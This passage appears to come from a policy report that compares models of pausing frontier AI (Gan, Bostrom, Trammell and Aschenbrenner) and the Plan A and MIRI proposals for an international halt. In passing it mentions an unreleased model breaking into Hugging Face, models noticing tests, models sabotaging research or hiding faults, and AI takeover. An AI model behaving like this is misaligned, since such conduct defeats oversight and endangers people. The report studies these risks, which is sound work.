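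Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months, when AI systems are speeding up their own development. By month 15.9, pausing has begun to add more risk than it removes, because the current model is so dangerous and so little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A developer that waited for unmistakable signs of danger could therefore pause too late.

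This result assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the experts, perhaps because a system still under control then helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained shortly before that point makes all later development safer, so a late pause can still be worthwhile.

### Why faster progress might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar accounting to all technology and the whole future. They begin with state risk, where the hazard depends only on the current level of technology. Total risk, H, is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. A level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year that lasts a century adds 0.1 to H. If technology advances twice as fast, that level lasts 50 years and adds 0.05. Faster progress therefore brings dangerous levels sooner but reduces the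 time spent at each.

Stopping altogether is the worst choice under these assumptions, because any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent after 1,000 years and more than 99 percent after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If they kept repeating the century, one of those standoffs would presumably end in war.

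Speed helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe. The main reason to expect this, given in Aschenbrenner's earlier work, is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one simulation with a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run, and moving technology ahead by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

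Transition risk, by contrast, comes from taking a dangerous step, so delay alone does not reduce it. Suppose the future holds three dangerous experiments, each with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all three is 0.9³, or 73 percent, whether people carry them out over three years or thirty. Cancelling the last experiment would raise that chance to 81 percent, so a permanent stop can save lives that a delay would not.

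That example assumes each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by making the hazard proportional to speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). The risk of getting from one level of technology to another is then proportional to speed^(ζ−1), so speed makes no difference when ζ is 1. When ζ is 2, halving the speed cuts the monthly hazard to a quarter and doubles the number of months, which halves H. If the developer with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe faced only this kind of risk, halving the speed would reduce the chance to 50 percent, even if nobody learned anything. When ζ is 0.5, the same slowdown would raise the chance from 75 to 86 percent.

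For AI, ζ could well be above 1, because a developer that trains new models in quick succession has less time to find the faults of one before building the next. But a single precaution can sometimes cover many experiments. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases helps contain an accident at any number of laboratories.

When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can lie between a standstill and today's speed. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that, at today's speed, state risk contributes 0.1 to H and transition risk contributes 0.9.

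| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.1 | 0.9 | 63% |
| One third of today's | 0.3 | 0.3 | 45% |
| One tenth of today's | 1.0 | 0.09 | 66% |

Slowing to a third of today's speed reduces risk considerably, but slowing to a tenth leaves more risk than not slowing at all. In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

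People who want AI to advance faster have taken up this research. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, discusses it under the heading "Why faster may be safer". But the main result concerns speeding up all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards improve no faster than before, and the acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival to zero. A rule that slows frontier AI while safety research and cyber defence continue is closer to that example than to a general slowdown.

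Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They assume that governments choose the best policy for the wealth and technology they have, but acknowledge that other researchers think real policy on existential risk falls far short of that.

### Waiting while people die of other causes

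In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because all of these people will die without a major advance in medicine.

The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If launching now had a probability x of killing everyone, it would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 was more than 40, so x would have to be below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33 percent.

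Waiting is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk fast enough. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, launching at once is best. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists these waits, among others.

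| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Under the formula, an early launch is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting removes little risk while people keep dying of other causes. An early launch is also best when progress is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of what they can do. The best wait is generally longest when progress is between these extremes. Even the best launch date can leave a lot of risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when there is still a 19 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year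 would then lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than it would save by reducing the risk.

Small changes in what people value can shift the best choice between launching at once and never launching. Under the basic formula, with a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, launching at once is best. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, it is best never to launch. If they also expect life after launch to be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

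### Pausing early or late

Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a pause between building it and deploying it. In the first period, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once the real system exists, they can probe it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year, then much more slowly. A month of delay therefore improves safety most just after the system exists. Some versions of the model even favor a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI to leave more time for the pause before deployment.

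In Gan's scenario, an early pause is usually better than a later one. If safety research is equally productive at every stage, pausing for a year at the start and moving research compute to safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. (This pause lowers the risk further than the one that leaves 40 percent because it devotes 11 times the usual share of compute to safety.) A later start has a real advantage only if research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings also lose much of their value. For example, if productivity triples by the end and half of what researchers learn on the first model no longer applies to the last, the best pause begins after nine months and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

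In his basic model, Bostrom also assumes that a finished system is harmless until its developer deploys it, whereas Gan assumes that a capable model is dangerous whenever it runs. The Hugging Face break-in supports Gan's assumption, because the main attacker was an unreleased model in a test environment. A late pause would need much better containment than OpenAI had in July 2026.

Bostrom also finds that a developer does better by responding to evidence than by fixing the length of a pause in advance. For example, a developer could test its system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, then launch early if the system keeps passing and continue the work if it fails. The tests Bostrom imagines can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Real tests have a further weakness,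 because recent models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's new paper leaves out people who have not been born yet, and counting their lives equally changes the balance completely. Ord estimates that moving all progress by a year matters about as much as a one-in-a-million change in humanity's chance of survival. By that estimate, if a year's pause lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, its benefit would be about a thousand times greater than the harm from the delay. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be justified on this view if they make extinction less likely, and he says that the new paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

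In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the calculation reflects the preferences of even the people it counts. Many of them care about future generations, and he expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

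Bostrom notes that the risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so launching would be the better choice under the simplest model. Almost everyone would reject that trade, including people who care only about those now living, so average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions.

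Delay can still lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if superintelligence had arrived earlier and gone well. But in Bostrom's basic model, death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. In practice, new treatments would first have to pass trials and reach patients, so a year's delay would probably cause fewer deaths than the total that occur in a year.

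### Four rules for pacing a developer

The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to slow frontier developers. Gan tested versions of them under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. In every set, the chance of catastrophe was 75 percent if developers continued at full speed.

| Rule | AI Futures Project's example | Gan's range for the change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving frontier models | All compute serves customers | Falls by 21 to 68 points if research compute moves to safety |
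| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | Models at least nine months old | From a fall of 36 points to a rise of 12 |
| Cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | From a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24 |

A pause is the easiest rule to set up because inspectors would only have to check that no compute was training or improving models. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare for the restart, for instance by generating training data in advance.

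Required minimum shares of compute for other uses would leave about 5 percent for capability research. Inspectors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to work on capabilities would pay for all of that work but share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their company's best methods for fear of revealing them.

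Under the lag, a new model could not help build its successor until it was nine months old. This would slow recursive self-improvement most when progress was fastest. It would also delay a model's first chance to sabotage AI research or train the next model to share its goals. Inspectors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

The AI Futures Project considers the cap on risk the best rule in principle. Independent assessors with an employee's access would estimate the danger at each company, and a company could stay under the cap by withdrawing a misbehaving model, choosing a safer design or slowing down. But the estimates would be subjective, companies would press for low ones, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The proposed limit is also far laxer than those in other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one in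 a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The cap and the lag can raise the chance of catastrophe because they delay development mostly in its late stages, when the model in use is already dangerous. The AI Futures Project regards late delay as an advantage, since smarter models could help with safety research. In Gan's tests it pays if safety research does become more productive as models or compute improve, or if danger continues after the takeoff. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points and the minimum shares raise it by 5.4. (Gan sets the lag at 21 months in this comparison, so that it delays development by as much as the other rules.)

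### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan finds that whether a developer can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

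Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would have a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times (log₂ 57). With every chip devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the work takes about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, which are the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 months of delay the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months are not enough, and no rule can both keep the hazard under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

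The developer also has to build the models in that time. Gan's solution is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow the original development path a year late. Compute would have quadrupled by then, so capability research would need only an eighth of it, and safety research could use the rest. The developer can keep both promises this way if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed level. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed level, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

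Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because supply returns to normal afterwards, but a company that depends on its customers' payments might not survive 30 months without them. If the government could be confident that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough. The loss would then be 4.1 percent over five years, though still about half over the first two. Better measurements of safety research would therefore greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises.

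If safety research is less productive than expected, a fixed pause or fixed shares of compute keep development on schedule, but the risk rises. Under a ceiling, the monthly risk stays low but development is delayed. Gan's ceiling delays it by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a rival would then be under great pressure to lift the ceiling while safety research is going badly.

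A monthly ceiling can also permit a large total risk. Gan's ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies combined. If they stayed at that ceiling for 30 months, H would reach 1.48, which is a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The plans Gan tests carry much less risk because their hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk would prevent such a high total, but it would be just as hard to reconcile with a deadline.

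### Overhang and other ways a pause can backfire

Unused compute and methods build up during a pause. Bostrom warns that this overhang could cause explosive progress once the pause ends, leaving people no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on ordinary home computers, where no government could control them.

Growing compute can make a pause reduce risk, because a developer that moves through dangerous levels faster spends less time at them. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute quadruples but nobody learns anything. Waiting adds 0.028 to H. Afterwards the developer passes through the most dangerous levels roughly 1.4 times as fast, which lowers H by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the model in use is dangerous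 enough that waiting adds more risk than the later speed removes.

This benefit disappears if sudden jumps are dangerous in themselves. Gan assumes that the risk of each step does not depend on how fast the developer takes it, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of ζ = 1. If ζ = 2, moving 1.4 times as fast would make the steps 1.4 times as risky in total, and the same pause would raise the chance of catastrophe to between 77 and 78 percent. Much of the worry about overhang therefore depends on ζ, which nobody has measured for AI.

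Limiting compute for capability research after the pause would reduce the overhang, but developers could still save up better algorithms and use them all at once. The AI Futures Project expects the problem to be worse after a long international agreement than after a domestic pause of about a year, because far more unused compute would have built up.

Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would help. Badly designed rules could take up safety researchers' time with paperwork. An exemption for national security could push AI development into military programmes with less public oversight, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

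Bostrom thinks these dangers are smaller when a leading developer voluntarily gives up part of its lead by pausing, because the pause ends automatically once a competitor catches up. Such a pause would also be short, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A voluntary pause of a year would need competitors to stop too.

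## Proposals for an international pause

If an American developer paused for a year, its foreign competitors would probably continue, so a long pause would need an agreement between governments. Two groups have described what one might contain. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 better known as Plan A, the United States and China slow AI development together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at MIRI, drafted an agreement to halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely, with no date for resuming.

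Researchers at the AI Futures Project think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Plan A is therefore openly a postponement, and the case for it depends on what people would do with the extra ten years.

### Two plans

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out Plan A year by year. In 2029 an American president proposes a deal and China accepts, partly because it fears what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. All new training stops for about a year, while existing models remain available to customers. Research resumes in 2030 under joint rules, and developers raise capability gradually until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Capability then stays at that level for five years while researchers work on alignment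 with the help of those systems. In 2040 regulators begin to allow stronger models.

Between 2030 and 2040 developers publish almost all their research but keep model weights and customers' conversations private. This lets rivals and auditors see how each model was trained, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Most progress comes from adding compute, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm.

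Under the MIRI draft, countries would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The ban would start at a tenth of the compute threshold above which European law presumes systemic risk, so it would rule out new frontier models, but people could keep using today's. Countries would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence by other routes. Without the research ban, better algorithms would soon weaken the compute limit, as they weaken the thresholds in existing laws.

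| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops in 2029, resumes in 2030, holds at expert level from 2035 to 2040 | None above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring from 10^22 |
| Research | Almost all public | Illegal if it advances towards superintelligence |
| Chips | Companies with over 0.001 percent of world compute declare them | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents move to monitored sites |
| Response to a breach | Each side destroys the other's new data centres | Sanctions first, sabotage or force as a last resort |
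| End | Gradual restart in 2040 | When development is safe, with no date |

The limit of 16 chips fits the training ban fairly well. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The draft's plan for responding to a breach is less convincing. It would let countries sabotage, seize or even bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed, but few governments would bomb a nuclear power over a training run.

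### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

Both plans start with an inventory of chips, much as nuclear safeguards start with an inventory of uranium and plutonium. In Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare their chips first. Within a year, every company with more than about 2,800 does the same. Analysts compare sellers' records with buyers', and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. About 1 percent of sales remain unexplained, mostly because smugglers kept no customer lists or owners scrapped old chips. Hamamoto reports that satellite images lead inspectors to half of these chips, and that governments offer cash and an amnesty for the rest.

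If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the world's compute in the scenario, the total is about 280 million. A secret project with 1 percent of that would have 2.8 million, nearly twice the capacity of the largest AI data centre in November 2026, but the open projects would still have about a hundred times as much. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) puts the hidden share at up to 1.5 percent and reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

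Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on data centres, but these images cannot show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) examines one way to rule out large-scale training, which is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the groups must exchange a two-byte update for each parameter after every training step. Each exchange would total 2 terabytes and take 33 minutes over a connection limited to 1 gigabyte a second, and training takes many thousands of steps. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, so customers would hardly notice the limit. However, developers could exchange updates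 less often or compress them, so inspectors would have to account for this when setting the limit.

Inspectors could also copy some of the traffic between machines in a data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya describes devices that do this without interrupting the traffic. The devices would probably sample at random, because the traffic is too fast to record in full. Cankaya estimates that they would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to a data centre's upfront cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. That is much less than the chips cost, but the technology still needs development. Alexander expects the kind of monitoring equipment Plan A needs to take one or two years to prepare, so the scenario begins with the cruder step of stopping all training.

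*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses how much harder it is to prove that something is not happening than that it is, and how an inspector who sees enough to be sure may also see trade or military secrets. Plan A reduces the conflict over secrets by making companies publish their algorithms. But anyone with hidden chips can then use those algorithms without having to invent them.

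### Dry tinder

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects to Plan A's reliance on more compute. It argues that if the deal collapsed, developers would resume the race with far more chips than they had when the deal began. It compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city, then building large structures out of dry wood to study the fire.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the world's compute will grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. If an international deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5², or 25, times as fast as it would have been without a deal. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the factor would be 5⁴, or about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year without a deal would take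 about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

These factors depend heavily on how much compute speeds up research. In Gan's work on slowing AI, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the intelligence explosion would be ten times as fast if the pause collapsed in 2033 and 100 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. A year's progress would then take about five weeks in the first case and four days in the second, which is still too fast for outsiders to test one model before the next arrives.

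The overhang would include software, because developers would have to publish new algorithms, including those that regulators judged too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the rules could then adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. More companies and countries would also have the means to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start one first if it suspected that another was about to.

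Whether a deal is worth the risk of collapse depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. A member of the AI Futures Project puts the chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years at about 50 percent. Suppose a deal that holds leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. If the chance without a deal is 75 percent, the deal reduces the risk even if its collapse would make catastrophe certain, because the overall risk is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 100, or 51 percent. If the chance without a deal is only 10 percent, the deal reduces the risk only if the chance of catastrophe after a collapse is below 18 percent. The less dangerous someone thinks AI would be without a deal, the more reason they have to object to Plan A's extra compute.

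### Destroying each other's data centres

The AI Futures Project designed a deterrent to breaking the deal, called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal ended, the project expects that America and Canada would try to seize China's data centres, and that China would "self-destruct their compute rather than let it fall into American hands" (quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). China would likewise try to seize America's data centres in Mongolia. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips, in roughly the same proportions as before the deal.

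Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under their proposal, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive attempt to dominate AI alone. Plan A would make that sabotage easier by having rivals agree in advance on where the targets are located.

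But the victim of a breach would have to act very quickly. If an intelligence explosion took a day or two, an alarm that came after three days would be useless. A cheat could also copy its best model to a safe place before losing its data centres. Forethought considers the decision to retaliate an even bigger problem. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to strike back, so neither attacks. With data centres, the same expectation would discourage the victim from punishing a cheat, because the victim would then lose its own data centres too.

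China would have a particular reason to hesitate before punishing an American breach. If it triggered the destruction, it would end up much weaker relative to the United States than if it raced. In Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20 percent, a ratio of less than two to one, but the reserves are split 80 to 8, or ten to one, in favor of the United States.

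The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a country that cheated could otherwise rebuild quickly. Hamamoto reports that AI and robots do about 85 percent of all work, by value, in 2035 in the scenario, so carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy the data centres before anyone could stop the strikes.

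Other countries complicate the deterrent further. If Europe caught up, the United States might need China's help to destroy European data centres, and China might prefer to side with Europe. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both would bargain over their own interests. Both would also be attacked if the deal failed.

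### Freezing chips instead of software

Forethought proposes instead to ban new AI chips and chip factories, then let capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, developers would race with roughly the chips they had when it began. But researchers would have to get more out of each chip, which could lead to smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can read. With plenty of compute, developers could use larger, less efficient models that write out their reasoning.

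Software also leaks to secret projects far more easily than chips do. A freeze on chips would therefore require developers to guard their algorithms, whereas Plan A proposes publishing them. Secrecy would make it harder for other countries to check how a model was trained.

Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with a freeze on chips, because governments could reverse it more easily. If unreadable models proved too dangerous, countries could build more chips. They would find it much harder to destroy chips they had already built, because the chips would be so valuable. The argument is convincing as long as nobody knows whether the threat to destroy data centres would work.

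### The agreement clock

More chips also help a country that cheats catch up faster while a deal is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If it cheated from the start, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it would have fewer of them left to copy as the gap closed. The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but both keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up.

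If the follower cheats on a pause, the leader has to discover the project and restart its own before the follower catches up. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond, and 1 if both race. A country that keeps waiting while its rival cheats gets 0.6, so it would rather restart and get 1. If the chance of discovery in time is p, cheating has an expected payoff of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2. Complying is at least as good once p reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

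Inspectors who have more time can reach a 32 percent chance of finding a secret project with less effort. If they would find it at a rate of m per month and have w months, their chance of finding it is p = 1 − e^(−mw), so m must be at least 0.383/w. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither country will spend more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from complying and racing.

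| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of deterring cheating reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when catching up takes 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race.

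Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going through month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that a country that cheated could not catch up before the scheduled restart. The countries could also agree that the follower will match the leader's safety research, and verify that it does. Gan's simulation suggests that this would cut the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by 32 percent. If the same cut lowers the risk under cooperation in the game from 10 to 6.8 percent, the value of complying rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, so cooperation lasts through month 25.5. Cooperation ends sooner if the leader reacts slowly. If it needs two months to restart, the last safe date is month 10.9.

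Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. Deterrence also doesn't guarantee safety, since a government that cheated despite a 32 percent chance of discovery would succeed 68 percent of the time. The threat to restart may not always be credible. If a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than race. Safety research would gradually make a race less dangerous and the threat more credible, but at the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

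Gan's model offers mixed evidence on whether Plan A's five-year pause could hold. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, while Forethought's figures for Plan A imply a doubling about every 18 months after 2034. At that slower rate, the model's 18.9 months would become nearly five years. But Plan A also makes the two countries more alike, because both use the same published algorithms and China gets a larger share of chips. If Gan's follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months, and at the baseline monitoring cost an agreement could not hold even at the start. A freeze on chips would help here too, since catch-up time falls only because compute grows.

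### Concentrated power and permanent bans

Critics have called chip tracking an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers with a story about technologists who insisted that only a world dictatorship could enforce ordinary rules. He has a good case that Plan A's starting thresholds are not dystopian, because a company would need about $18 million worth of chips before it had to declare them. The MIRI draft sets a much lower threshold, which would cover clusters that a university department could own.

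The charge becomes more serious the longer a ban lasts. If algorithms keep improving, the chips needed for a dangerous model might eventually fit in an ordinary laboratory. Alexander concedes that governments would then have to trust each other to make a deal, and that preventing this entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian. The MIRI draft's ban on research would slow the improvement, but governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines.

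Plan A is meant to spread power. If companies publish how they train their models, it is harder for anyone to build in hidden loyalties, and no single company or country has a monopoly. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that this would last and expects a frightened US government to take over the AI companies. Forethought worries more about China. If the deal failed, China would come out of it with better algorithms and, unless the deterrent had worked, far more chips. Forethought thinks that if China then won the race, the likely result would be a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A reduces the danger of AI taking over by much more than it increases the danger of such a dictatorship.

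Someone also has to decide when the pause ends. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how countries would see and destroy each other's compute but contains no real procedure for making decisions. A temporary pause could become permanent if every major country had a veto over restarting. If a small committee decided instead, its members would control the most valuable technology in the world.

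Neither plan rules out a permanent ban. The MIRI draft has no end date, and Plan A lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of advanced AI. The AI Futures Project considers collapse more likely, and thinks that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties lasted decades.

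### What would make a pause more than a postponement

Plan A's main proposal is to hold AI at a level where it can do research but people can still contain it. In a comparison that Hamamoto summarises, Lifland estimates that Plan A would allow a million researcher-years of safety work before AI became capable of taking over, compared with 200 in a race at nearly full speed. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 72 percent under Plan A and 25 percent in the race, but warns that the precise figures are rough guesses. A difference near that size would change AI's trajectory, and the change would outlast the pause because people would keep the knowledge they had gained.

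Most of those researcher-years would come from AI systems, so the estimate depends on whether people can trust the systems' work. Kokotajlo acknowledges that a capable model might hide its faults until it no longer needed to. The MIRI draft avoids relying on such systems by stopping AI development well below that level of capability, but then people have to do most of the research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough.

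The terms of the restart may matter as much as the length of the pause. In Gan's model, a race at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of a global catastrophe, and a joint 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. This result assumes that the first country to finish the transition ends the danger for everyone. If the other country's programme also finishes, using its weaker safety methods, the chance of catastrophe after the same pause is 79 percent. An agreement would therefore have to cover safety research in both countries and the period after the pause, including what happens to the extra chips.

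### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a pause like the ones in these plans. Hamamoto mentions a US–China summit on 24 September 2026. The dialogue that the two presidents promised in Shenzhen in November concerns nuclear risks. China's foreign ministry has dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Five of Plan A's authors estimate the chance of anything like their plan happening at between 3 and 15 percent, and they consider a race at nearly full speed the most likely path.

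The AI Futures Project now suggests that the United States slow its own developers first and then invite China to do the same. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn so much from American models. By Gan's figures, the United States could pause for about a year while waiting for Beijing to join.
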